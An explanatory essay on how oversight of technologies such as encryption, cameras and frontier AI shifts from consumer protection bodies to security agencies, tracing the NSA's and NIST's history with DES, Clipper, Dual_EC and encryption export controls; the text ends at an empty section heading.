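# When oversight of a technology moves from consumer protection to national security agencies, and what past cases predict for frontier AI

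## What it means for oversight to move to security agencies

Consumer protection oversight guards buyers and users against deception, unfair treatment and unsafe products. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does most of this work. Sometimes a government decides that a product bears on defence, intelligence or foreign threats, and gives a security agency some authority over it. That agency may be a defence department, an intelligence service, or a civilian office with a security mandate. Such agencies have overseen encryption, satellites, commercial spyware, drones, home routers and apps that collect personal data. Artificial intelligence is the newest case. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models.

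What changes for a company and its customers is easiest to see by following one product through both systems.

### A home camera before the FTC

In a hypothetical case, a foreign company makes a home camera that American shops sell as "secure". Every unit ships with the same password, and strangers have started watching people's living rooms.

American law forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". According to an FTC (2025) memo on the agency's powers, a practice is deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to them or to competition. The word "secure" on the box is probably deceptive, and the shared password is probably unfair. The law applies even though the maker is foreign, because it covers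 foreign commerce that causes foreseeable injury inside the United States.

Staff begin with an investigation, which is normally non-public. They can send the maker a civil investigative demand for documents, testimony, written answers and the camera itself. The maker can ask the full Commission to narrow the demand, and if the maker refuses to comply, the FTC has to go to a federal court to enforce the demand. Once the Commission has "reason to believe" that the maker broke the law, it can issue a complaint setting out the charges. If the maker settles, which it can do without admitting anything, the FTC puts the proposed order on the public record, usually for thirty days of comment, before deciding whether to make it final. If the maker contests the charges, an administrative law judge holds something close to a trial. Either side can appeal to the Commission, and the maker can take the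 Commission's decision to a federal court of appeals and then try the Supreme Court.

One weakness of this system is that the FTC itself hears the first two rounds of a contested case it has brought. Another is that getting refunds after such a case takes a separate lawsuit, in which the FTC must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Careless password design may not meet that standard. But an order to stop shipping the shared password would address the defect itself, and the order would be public.

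### The same camera as a security threat

A security agency would start by examining the maker. If its analysts judged that the maker's home government could force the company to hand over footage from houses near military bases, the agency would have a case against the company even if no customer had been deceived or injured.

One tool is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that cannot receive US goods without a licence. Commerce's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), first published it in 1997 to flag buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened to include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated November 2025), a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy approves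 each change. A maker can be listed even if it has never handled an American product. BIS publishes each approved listing in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, with the licence requirement and the policy for judging applications, which is usually a presumption of denial.

The maker can ask the committee in writing, with supporting documents, to be removed from the list, but it stays on the list while it waits. The committee has thirty days from receiving the request to answer, and under the BIS procedure its answer is the "final agency decision". The procedure has no equivalent of the FTC's hearing before a judge.

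The families who own the camera gain nothing. American chip firms now need a licence to supply its maker, but shops may still sell the camera, and its password is unchanged. To stop sales, the government would need another measure, such as the Covered List, the Federal Communications Commission's list of equipment it judges a security risk. New equipment on that list cannot get the approval it needs for sale, but listing the camera would not fix the ones already installed in people's homes.

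The FTC is badly placed to judge whether a foreign intelligence service can pressure a manufacturer. If the manufacturer never made any promises on the subject, the FTC has little basis for acting under its deception standard. A security agency can act on that kind of risk before anyone is harmed, but outsiders can rarely check the judgement behind its decision.

### Transfer, added veto and return

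In a **transfer**, a security agency replaces the civilian office, as would happen if Congress moved oversight of cameras from the FTC to a security agency. In an **added veto**, the security agency gains a say beside the civilian office, as would happen if the FTC kept pursuing the password problem while Commerce restricted the maker. In a **return**, oversight moves back when a security agency gives up power it held. Added vetoes are easy to overlook because the civilian office keeps its staff and statute and goes on bringing cases.

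Whether a department is doing national security oversight depends on the powers it uses, whatever its name. The Commerce Department, for example, does much of its work helping American firms sell abroad, but it also licenses sensitive exports. A single branch did both jobs until 1985, when the Reagan administration separated them (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now licenses goods with both civilian and military uses, but the Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application. A department that objects can appeal through a series of committees to a board of cabinet secretaries, and finally to the president. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the director of the CIA sit on the board without a vote.

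The Commerce Department can also act alone. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the order to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

Some Commerce export licences serve economic policy rather than security. After the Second World War, Congress kept export controls mainly to stop foreign demand from driving up prices at home. In 1949 it added foreign policy and national security to the law's purposes. Commerce acts as a security agency when it refuses to license a steel export because the buyer supplies a hostile army, but not when it refuses because steel is scarce at home.

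### The machinery of export control

An export control is a rule that allows a product, software or technical knowledge to go to foreigners only with a government licence or under an exception. The United States keeps two main lists of controlled items. The State Department runs the munitions list, which covers arms, and the Commerce Department runs the dual-use list, which covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses.

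Which list a product is on matters a good deal. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) compares the rules at the time. State could refuse a licence on grounds as general as the national interest, and had no deadline. Commerce had 120 days, could refuse only for specific reasons such as likely diversion to a forbidden country, and had to consider whether foreign competitors sold an equivalent. By 2021 both departments had deadlines, but the munitions list was still more burdensome. Fergusson and colleagues give the example of a foreign-made product with American parts. If even one part is on the munitions list, whatever its value, the owner needs State's approval to re-export the product. For most dual-use parts, a licence is required only when controlled American content exceeds 25%.

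The 1996 comparison also said that courts could review Commerce's licensing decisions but not State's, a contrast that is hard to rely on today. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) ordinarily requires a federal agency to publish a proposed rule and take comments before the rule binds anyone, and it lets a company ask a court to set the result aside. The act exempts military and foreign affairs functions from public notice and comment. The State Department explicitly claims this exemption for arms exports, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative Procedures* describe these decisions as "highly discretionary" and outside review under the act. For dual-use goods, Congress passed a separate exemption in 2018 that takes export control out of the act's rulemaking and judicial review sections, with two exceptions.

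In March 2025 a State Department notice extended the foreign affairs label towards trade in general. Lawyers interviewed for Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) expected judges to decide for themselves whether to accept this.

Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a *deemed export*, which the law treats as a shipment to that person's home country. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a demonstration or an oral briefing counts as a release. An employer may therefore need a licence before an engineer can explain a design to a foreign colleague in the same office. BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed-export applications in 2019, about 4% of all the applications it reviewed. Some 44% of the deemed-export applications concerned Chinese nationals.

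The most discreet instrument is the *is-informed letter*, in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for a named item. The letter is confidential, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, and according to Lawfare it takes effect without the delay of notice and comment. It can cover items that were previously uncontrolled. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) reports that chip companies received such letters in 2022, before the public rule of October 7 on sales to China, and includes a lawyer's complaint that the letters do not treat everyone equally. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) also describes the letters as frequent precursors of public restrictions, so the secrecy is often temporary, but the recipient has to obey in the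 meantime. BIS can now send similar notices about imports. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *“Is-informed” notices*, it may tell a single importer of connected-vehicle hardware that it needs a specific authorisation.

Export controls by one country achieve little if another country sells the same thing. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through CoCom, a committee that restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, was established in 1996 and is looser. Its members, 42 of them in 2021, agree on a munitions list and a dual-use list, which each member applies through its own laws and licensing decisions. The arrangement is not legally binding, is not aimed at any particular country, and does not let members block each other's sales. Changes to the lists need consensus, so one member can keep a new technology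 off them. A government that wants to go further can impose controls alone, but its exporters then risk losing customers to foreign suppliers.

### Why security powers spread

The best-known account of this shift in security studies is *securitisation*, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They argue that no issue is inherently a security issue. It becomes one when someone with standing presents it as a threat to the survival of something people value, and the audience accepts this. Leaders can then take measures that ordinary politics would not allow. When this happens to a camera, people discuss its footage as an asset for a foreign intelligence service rather than as a privacy problem, and they stop arguing about passwords. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, applies the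 idea to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It accepts that such models warrant some security attention, but objects that a small group is deciding who may use them, on terms that outsiders cannot see.

Critics of the theory, including Didier Bigo and Thierry Balzacq, say it puts too much weight on dramatic declarations. Bigo argues that security spreads largely through the routine work of officials who keep lists, share data and find new uses for their tools. Export control fits that description fairly well. An is-informed letter, for example, is read by only one company, so it has no audience to persuade. The theory also deliberately sets aside whether the threat is real, which is usually what a regulator most needs to know.

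The legal scholars Eichensehr and Hwang (2023), in *National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions*, studied the bureaucratic kind of growth in the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of departments, chaired by the Treasury, that reviews foreign investments. *FDI Like You're FDR* (2022) describes an older view that security policy and economic affairs should stay separate, and in theory the committee kept its reviews narrow. Its first case, in 1987, was the sale of a Silicon Valley chipmaker to Fujitsu of Japan. In 2019 it made a Chinese company give up the dating app Grindr, reportedly for fear of what the app's data could reveal about US officials. In 2021 it refused to clear a Chinese purchase of Magnachip, a South Korean chipmaker with no employees, factories or sales operations in the United States. The committee apparently relied on the firm's Delaware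 incorporation and New York stock listing.

Eichensehr and Hwang call this growth "national security creep" and attribute it to governments treating economic strength as part of national security. Both parties in Congress want to counter China, so legislators have given the executive broad powers and urged officials to use them. The remaining check is the courts, which might defer to the new economic claims as they usually do to security claims, become more sceptical of all security claims, or keep deferring on war and terrorism while examining economic cases more closely. Eichensehr and Hwang saw early signs of a shift away from simple deference. Two firms, including the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, won preliminary injunctions against their inclusion on a US investment blacklist.

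McCusker (2025) is harsher, arguing that the committee has become a gatekeeper to the American economy "under the guise of national security", without strong judicial review or a duty to explain itself. Takiguchi (2026) points to the uncertainty this creates for foreign investors. Eichensehr and Hwang decline to say whether the creep is good or bad, because nobody agrees on what national security requires and much of the evidence is secret. They also acknowledge that some of the deals it deters may deserve to fail. Their caution seems right. Location data on soldiers is useful to a foreign intelligence service, and a rise in the number of reviews could reflect either a growing bureaucracy or a growing threat.

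Both accounts explain the growth of security agencies' power better than its retreat. Lost sales can evidently shift power back towards the civilian side. Congress loosened export controls in 1969 and through the 1970s, after American exporters complained that they were losing sales to European and Japanese rivals. The Obama administration later moved less sensitive parts from the munitions list to the dual-use list, and the State Department's yearly caseload fell by 56% between 2010 and 2018.

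### What to ask of each case

Eight questions make it possible to compare technologies as different as satellites and dating apps:

- Who gained power, and did a civilian office lose any?
- What triggered the change?
- Which legal instrument did the government use?
- What did it publish, and what did it keep back?
- Who could appeal, and to whom?
- Which other countries joined?
- What became of the ordinary consumer harms, the equivalents of the camera's shared password?
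- Did a later government or legislature reverse the change?

Reversal is on the list because oversight does not always move towards security agencies. Oversight of encryption began with those agencies and moved towards civilian control. Oversight of communications satellites moved to the State Department and then back.

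## Encryption standards: the NSA and the civilian standards office since 1975

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) was the first body to oversee it. President Truman created the NSA by secret order in 1952 to centralise the interception of foreign communications, and the agency set out to control all cryptographic work in the country and largely succeeded. Almost no serious American research on cryptography appeared in print between 1949 and 1967. When an Air Force group under the cryptographer Horst Feistel began designing ciphers in the 1950s, the NSA appears to have had the work shut down. Feistel tried again at another research organisation, ran into what colleagues believed was NSA pressure, and moved to IBM.

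Lloyds Bank, an IBM customer, was installing cash machines across London. It feared that a gang with an accomplice in the telephone system could call each machine over a holiday weekend and make it pay out all its cash. IBM used Feistel's work to build an encryption system for the machines.

The civilian standards office is the National Bureau of Standards, part of the Commerce Department and later renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It writes the technical standards that products have to meet, including methods for testing whether fabrics burn, but it does not police companies as the FTC does. A 1965 law, the Brooks Act, let it recommend computer standards for federal purchasing. The government bought so many computers that private manufacturers usually followed those standards too.

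### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards publicly invited proposals for a standard way to encrypt unclassified government data. It got few replies, asked again in 1974, and chose IBM's entry after consulting the NSA. The result, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), took effect in 1977.

The NSA was divided about helping. Some staff argued that securing American communications mattered more than reading everyone else's. Others wanted to limit the damage, and a single dominant algorithm was attractive because it might drive out competing algorithms that the agency would otherwise have to worry about.

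One of outsiders' two complaints about the design was that the key was too short. IBM's original version used 128 bits and DES used 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, and 56 bits leaves about 72 quadrillion, few enough that a special-purpose machine might try them all. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), most participants at a 1976 workshop thought such a machine would cost $10 to $12 million and take between six months and ten years to try every key. One scientist expected that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day.

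The other complaint concerned the S-boxes, eight tables central to the algorithm that replace each group of six bits with four bits. The Bureau published the tables without explaining their design. IBM explained that the NSA's testing had turned up sensitive information and that the NSA had asked the company to stay quiet. Critics suspected that the tables contained a trapdoor.

The Senate committee's staff found that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient", had helped indirectly with the S-boxes, and had not tampered with the algorithm. But the staff published only a four-page summary of a classified study, so sceptics could not check the findings.

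Better evidence came in the 1990s, after academic researchers had rediscovered an attack called *differential cryptanalysis*. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way, then follows the difference through the sixteen rounds of scrambling. DES mixes in key bits with the exclusive-or operation (⊕), which outputs 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. Both messages meet the same key bits *k*, so the key drops out of the difference:

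(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The S-boxes then turn some input differences into particular output differences more often than into others. If that bias persists through enough rounds, an attacker with enough pairs of messages can recover the key.

Coppersmith (1994) revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that IBM's team had known of differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had chosen the cipher's substitution tables to resist it. Each input difference to a table can arise from 32 pairs of inputs, and the designers let no more than eight of those pairs produce the same output difference. As a result, the best differential attack required the target machine to encrypt more than 100 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, which made it impractical. After talks with the NSA, IBM withheld the design rules because they would have revealed a technique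 that worked against many other ciphers. Biham and Shamir write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that the silence lasted 18 years.

Coppersmith helped design the S-boxes, so he was not a neutral witness. But anyone can test the published tables against the rules, and outsiders had already worked out several of the rules by reverse engineering. The critics were therefore wrong about the S-boxes, but they were right about the key. The National Research Council judged that shortening it "clearly weakened the algorithm considerably", other things being equal.

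### Secrecy orders and the review of papers

While the Bureau was finishing DES, academics were breaking the NSA's monopoly on new ideas in cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the principle of public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Three researchers at MIT soon turned the idea into a working system, RSA. In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to an engineering society, warning that publishing such work could violate arms export rules. The MIT team stopped sending out its paper until journalists identified Meyer's employer and the NSA denied any part in the letter. The Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had acted alone.

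The government next acted officially, under a little-known provision of patent law that lets it order an inventor to keep both an invention and the order secret. Most such orders cover secret work that the government has paid for, or go to large corporations with little reason to object. In 1978 two went to private inventors: Carl Nicolai, who had built a telephone scrambler in Seattle, and George Davida, a computer science professor at the University of Wisconsin. Both fought the orders publicly, and the government backed down. It said that Nicolai's order had been a mistake, and that Davida's could not work because the university had already published the invention in a technical report.

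The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, then considered a draft bill that would have created a board with power to restrict sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years, backed by prison terms. He doubted that Congress would pass it, and the bill did not advance. In 1979 he gave the first public speech by an NSA director, warning that uncontrolled publication could harm national security and asking academics to negotiate.

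A panel convened by the American Council on Education, a universities' association, proposed a voluntary two-year trial. Researchers could send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency would review them promptly and request changes where it saw a danger. Hellman, one of the agency's sharpest critics over DES, voted for the plan. The trial began in 1980 and was still running in 1996, when the National Research Council reported that the NSA had requested only a few changes and that the scheme seemed to have had no lasting chilling effect on research. In one case the agency helped to lift a secrecy order on a patent application by Adi Shamir, one of RSA's inventors. The earlier compulsory secrecy orders had been withdrawn as soon as their targets objected in public, but the voluntary scheme lasted, probably because the NSA asked for so little.

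### Directive 145 and the Computer Security Act

In September 1984 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which set up a new process for protecting "sensitive" but unclassified information. It made the NSA's director responsible for reviewing and approving security standards for government computers and communications. The standards office had held the civilian part of that job since 1965, so on paper the directive transferred it to the NSA. Clinton Brooks, an adviser to a later NSA director, wrote in a 1992 memo that the NSA had "engineered" the directive.

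An order implementing the directive put a Defense Department team in charge of safeguarding information at every executive-branch department and its contractors. One of the contractors was Mead Data Central, which ran the Lexis and Nexis databases of court cases and news articles. In 1986 the company received visits from an Air Force group, from officials of agencies including the CIA and the NSA, and twice from the FBI. The visitors asked who used the system and whether the Soviets did. Mead dropped a database of unclassified government science in response. FBI agents also went to university libraries to find out what foreign students were reading, and librarians told them to come back with subpoenas.

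By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used DES, and banks relied on them. The agency then announced that it would stop endorsing DES products after 1988 and promote classified hardware incompatible with them. A representative of the American Bankers Association told Congress that the new algorithms "absolutely cannot be used by the banking industry", and that bankers had spent sixteen months teaching the NSA about their business.

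Jack Brooks, the Texas Democrat behind the 1965 act, was the main opponent in Congress. He objected to making national policy in "the basement of the White House and the backrooms of the Pentagon". The White House withdrew the implementing order soon after hearings began. The Computer Security Act of 1987 then returned legal responsibility for standards protecting sensitive unclassified information in federal computers to NIST, with the NSA as an adviser. In 1988 NIST used that authority to recertify DES over the NSA's objections.

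Congress did not give the standards office enough money to carry out the Computer Security Act of 1987. That year the NSA had 300 people and $40 million for unclassified computer security, while the standards office had 16 people and $1.1 million. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that carrying out the act would cost the office $4 to $5 million a year, but by 1990 the whole programme had $1.9 million.

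### The 1989 memorandum and the Clipper chip

NIST's office was small and needed the NSA's help, and in 1989 NIST's acting director, Raymond Kammer, signed a memorandum setting the terms. NIST would ask for the NSA's help on all matters involving cryptographic algorithms. A working group with three members from each agency would review proposed standards before the public saw them. If the group could not agree, the dispute could go to the secretaries of Commerce and Defense and then to the president. In effect, the memorandum added an NSA veto that Congress had not voted for. Kammer maintained that the NSA understood and accepted the Computer Security Act of 1987. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment disagreed, concluding that the arrangement could delay, change or kill a NIST standard without notice or the oversight the law required.

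NIST's first big test was a standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent an electronic document. NIST proposed RSA, which industry already used and which had survived twelve years of public attempts to break it. The NSA's representatives rejected it, presumably because RSA can also encrypt messages, and the working group made no progress for months. The NSA then offered its own algorithm and gave its reasons in a top-secret document. NIST proposed that algorithm to the public in 1991.

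Supporters of RSA fought the proposal bitterly and alleged a back door (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015, *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*). They had a commercial stake, since RSA was patented, and its high licence fees may have been one reason the NSA wanted something else. But some of the objections were sound. Researchers had shown that the proposed 512-bit key was not particularly secure, and checking a signature took about ten times as long as with RSA. The secret process had produced a weak first draft, and NIST responded to public comment by allowing keys of up to 1,024 bits before it adopted the standard in 1994. Lynn McNulty, then NIST's associate director for computer security, later said of these years that "we didn't do much to meet user requirements".

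In 1992 AT&T announced a mass-market telephone that encrypted calls with DES. Officials feared that such phones would defeat lawful wiretaps. Kammer and Clinton Brooks had already spent months persuading an uninterested FBI that encryption threatened its work. The bureau's involvement gave the NSA a public argument about crime just as the Cold War argument was losing force. On April 16, 1993, the White House announced a plan for the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls with Skipjack, a classified NSA algorithm. Custodians would hold a copy of each phone's decryption key in escrow so that law enforcement could recover it for a wiretap.

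Nearly everyone who answered NIST's request for comments opposed the standard, but NIST adopted it in February 1994. According to the National Research Council, people still disputed whether the NSA had exceeded the advisory role that the 1987 act allowed. The standard was voluntary, and private buyers could keep using DES. But AT&T put Clipper into a version of its phone, and customers who bought it had to trust an algorithm that independent experts could not inspect. The government also tried to promote escrow by offering easier export licensing for products that included it.

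### Dual_EC and the curve seeds

Encryption programs make their keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST approved several random number generators, including one from the NSA called Dual_EC. It relied on two fixed points on an elliptic curve, a type of equation widely used in cryptography. Whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number linking them. With that number and a short run of output, an eavesdropper could reconstruct the generator's internal state and predict its later output.

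In 2013 reporters working from documents leaked by the government contractor Edward Snowden described how the NSA had used the Dual_EC standard to keep encrypted data readable. Critics had been wrong to suspect a trapdoor in DES, but Dual_EC, which NIST had issued under its own name, did contain one. NIST withdrew the standard in 2014.

That cast doubt on a more important set of standards, the elliptic curves for digital signatures that NIST had published in 2000. Two of them, P-256 and P-384, now help secure much of the web. The designers built each curve by putting an arbitrary number, the *seed*, through a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, and using the result to set part of the curve's equation. This method stops anyone from choosing a weak curve directly, but someone who knew of a secret weakness could try seed after seed until one produced a vulnerable curve. The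 NSA had supplied the seeds and had never explained them. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, considers the suspicion reasonable, given Dual_EC.

The best available account was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had made the seeds by hashing a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and had forgotten the wording. Researchers searched for the phrase, and in 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 for it, or triple that if the winner gave the money to charity.

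Researchers at Anthropic claimed the bounty for the NIST elliptic curve seeds in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the seeds were "just timestamps". The NSA's programmer started an ordinary random number generator from the computer's clock and tested its output, twenty bytes at a time, until a seed gave a valid curve. Valsorda (2026) reproduced the method in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. The seed for P-256 was the 1,842nd candidate in a run started on August 16, 1997.

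The finding leaves very little room for a back door. Even if the NSA had been able to pick any second in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first sixteen suitable curves from each, it would have had about 2³⁰ options, or roughly a billion. The most serious scenario critics had worked out needed 2⁷⁰, about a trillion times as many. The method yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody has found the rule that excluded the rest. Valsorda's allowance of sixteen curves is meant to account for these unexplained exclusions.

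Few specialists had been seriously worried. Koblitz and Menezes had argued in 2015 that the NSA was unlikely to know of a weakness that public researchers had missed for so long. The doubts spread mainly among non-specialists, and Valsorda thinks they damaged confidence in sound systems. Robinson, writing for the non-profit that received the bounty, agrees that they weakened trust (*A Good Day for Cryptography*, 2026).

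The NSA could have prevented all this in 2000 by publishing a short program. By the time people pressed for an answer, Solinas remembered the wrong method, the colleague who wrote the code had forgotten the details, and a search for archives had failed.

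## Encryption export controls: from the munitions list to the Commerce Department

While the NSA and the standards office argued over which encryption Americans should use, the State Department controlled what they could sell abroad. No law restricted the sale or use of encryption inside the United States. But the munitions list covered all equipment and software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", so exporting a program that scrambled files required an arms licence. Armies and governments had been the main users of cryptography for most of its history, and the State Department listed items it considered inherently military, whoever the buyer was.

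State issued the licences, but it relied almost entirely on the NSA to decide which products needed one and on what terms, as the export lawyers Altman and McGlone explain in *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls*. State sometimes refused, on foreign policy grounds, a sale that the NSA was willing to approve, typically when the buyer was in China. The NSA, which intercepted foreign communications, therefore largely decided how well American products could protect those communications.

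The National Research Council's 1996 committee interviewed senior officials and identified two purposes behind the controls. The government wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption, although intelligence officials accepted that interception would get harder in the long run whatever they did. It also wanted to monitor and influence commercial products. A company that needed a licence had to explain its product in detail, and officials could negotiate changes before granting the licence.

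Companies found this process hard to plan around. The NSA offered to discuss designs early and in confidence, but it would not promise a licence for an unfinished product. It said decisions took a few weeks, counting from the formal application, while companies also counted the negotiations beforehand. One American firm wanted to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Its government contacts called approval a formality, but it was still waiting after more than a year. When the State Department refused a licence, the reasons could be classified, and the applicant could not appeal to an independent body.

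The government loosened the controls in steps. The committee's list, which came from the NSA, runs as follows:

- **1983:** State began to let one licence cover sales to many users.
- **1987 to 1990:** Products that checked identities or detected tampering, but did not keep messages secret, moved to the Commerce Department.
- **1990:** Mass-market software that did keep messages secret became eligible to move, case by case.
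- **1992:** Software makers won easier treatment for products with 40-bit keys.
- **1993:** Mass-market hardware became eligible to move, case by case.
- **1994:** State speeded up its licensing.
- **1995:** The Clinton administration proposed moving 64-bit software to Commerce if someone approved by the government held a copy of the keys.
- **1996:** Americans could take encryption products abroad for their own use without a licence. Officials had promised this two years earlier.

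Unlike other products, those made solely for banking could use encryption of any strength, because security officials agreed that the world's financial system needed protection.

### Forty bits

The 1992 deal covered software that used RC2 or RC4, two commercial ciphers, with a 40-bit key. The software had to prevent users from altering the encryption, and any public key used to exchange the secret key could be no longer than 512 bits. State published these conditions in a departmental newsletter rather than the Federal Register, and it could change them without public comment. The committee found no analytical reason for choosing 40 bits and thought the number was probably a political compromise.

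A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, took up a public challenge to read an order form sent in the "secure" mode of Netscape's web browser. Using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, Doligez found the key in eight days, after trying slightly more than half the possibilities. In January 1996 an MIT undergraduate also needed eight days, but with a single $83,000 graphics computer. It tested about 830,000 keys a second, so trying every key would have taken

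2⁴⁰ ÷ 830,000 ≈ 1.3 million seconds ≈ 15 days.

A 56-bit key, the length used in DES, has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, so the student's machine would have needed about 2,700 years to break one. A thousand such machines, costing $83 million, would have needed less than three years. With a 128-bit key, the single machine would have needed about 10²⁵ years, and no practical number of machines would have been enough. The government was therefore allowing exports of encryption that a student could break, but generally not of encryption too strong for anyone to break by trying keys.

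The 40-bit limit also left many Americans with weaker encryption. Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit encryption in American shops but limited the internet version to 40 bits because foreigners could download it. Downloading was more convenient, and far more Americans used the weaker version. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace if they knew and cared enough to do it. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and marketing and supporting two versions of a product was expensive.

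The committee concluded that export controls had weakened the encryption in many products sold in the United States. The FBI, which was worried about losing wiretaps, told the committee that the controls "may well have slowed the speed, proliferation, and volume" of American encryption sales. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a similar problem in June 2026, when Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones and disabled two AI models for everyone.

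### PGP and exports over the internet

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote PGP, a free email encryption program that began spreading over the internet in 1991. Federal prosecutors investigated whether he had illegally exported a munition, but closed the case in early 1996 without bringing charges. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cited the investigation in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) as one example of the export rules suppressing publication.

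It was unclear whether an American who put a program on an American server had exported it if a foreigner downloaded it. The National Research Council's committee could not find a formal document that answered the question. The closest thing was a letter that the State Department had sent to a lawyer in March 1994. It indicated that encryption software could go on a public server if the name of its folder changed every few minutes. A notice giving the current name, which foreigners could also read, would say that the software was for American and Canadian use only.

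Other controls had no basis in the wording of the regulations. The State Department and the NSA claimed authority over products that contained no encryption but were designed to let users add their own. Most companies complied without challenging this, though they disliked following an unwritten rule.

### The move to Commerce in 1996

On November 15, 1996, President Clinton signed Executive Order 13026 and ordered the transfer of commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. In *Memorandum on Encryption Export Policy*, Clinton (1996) cited encryption's growing civilian use and economic importance. The transfer took effect on December 30, but products designed for military use stayed under the State Department's control.

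The move would ordinarily have helped exporters a good deal, because Commerce's licensing rules were looser than State's and Commerce, unlike State, had to review its list periodically. But the executive order and the new regulations removed several of the usual advantages for encryption. The table compares the National Research Council's account of the two lists with the rules that applied to encryption after the move, as the Ninth Circuit and the executive order described them.

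| | State's munitions list | Commerce's ordinary rules | Commerce's encryption rules from December 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | None | 120 days | 90 days, but none once a case went to the president |
| Grounds for refusal | The national interest in general | Specific grounds, such as likely diversion to a forbidden country | Conflict with national security or foreign policy interests |
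| Court review | No | Yes | No |
| Equivalent foreign products | Officials could consider them | Officials had to consider them | Officials could consider them |

In the executive order, Clinton gave a reason for the last row. He had determined that encryption exports could harm national security even if foreigners sold comparable products, and that the facts about foreign competition could not be disclosed to the public or a court without exposing classified information.

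The new rules also excluded encryption software from Commerce's usual exemption for software that was already public. A printed book of encryption code could be exported freely, but the same code on a floppy disk needed a licence. Posting code online counted as an export unless the person posting it took precautions against foreign downloads.

*Letter to Congressional Leaders on Encryption Products Export Controls* (Clinton, 1996) states that the Justice Department also gained a place in licence reviews. The memorandum provided for encryption products to return to the munitions list if Congress later passed an export law too weak to control them. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) states that the decision "does not result in the decontrol of any of these items". A civilian department now handled the licensing, but the security agencies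 had given up very little power, so this was not yet a return to civilian oversight in practice.

*Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to building or marketing "key recovery" products. These would let officials with legal authority read encrypted messages "without the cooperation or knowledge of the user". Each company had to submit a business plan with milestones, and the Bureau renewed its permission every six months if the company kept to the plan. Products that already had key recovery could be exported with keys of any length, normally once the Bureau had approved whoever would hold the means of decryption.

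The government had tried to get similar access through the Clipper chip, but that scheme was voluntary. Now it was offering access to foreign markets in exchange. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, objected in *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) that key recovery would create a global surveillance system without privacy safeguards. International communications would stay vulnerable in any case, because the main American suppliers still had to meet the export limits.

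### The retreat from key recovery and the Wassenaar decision of 1998

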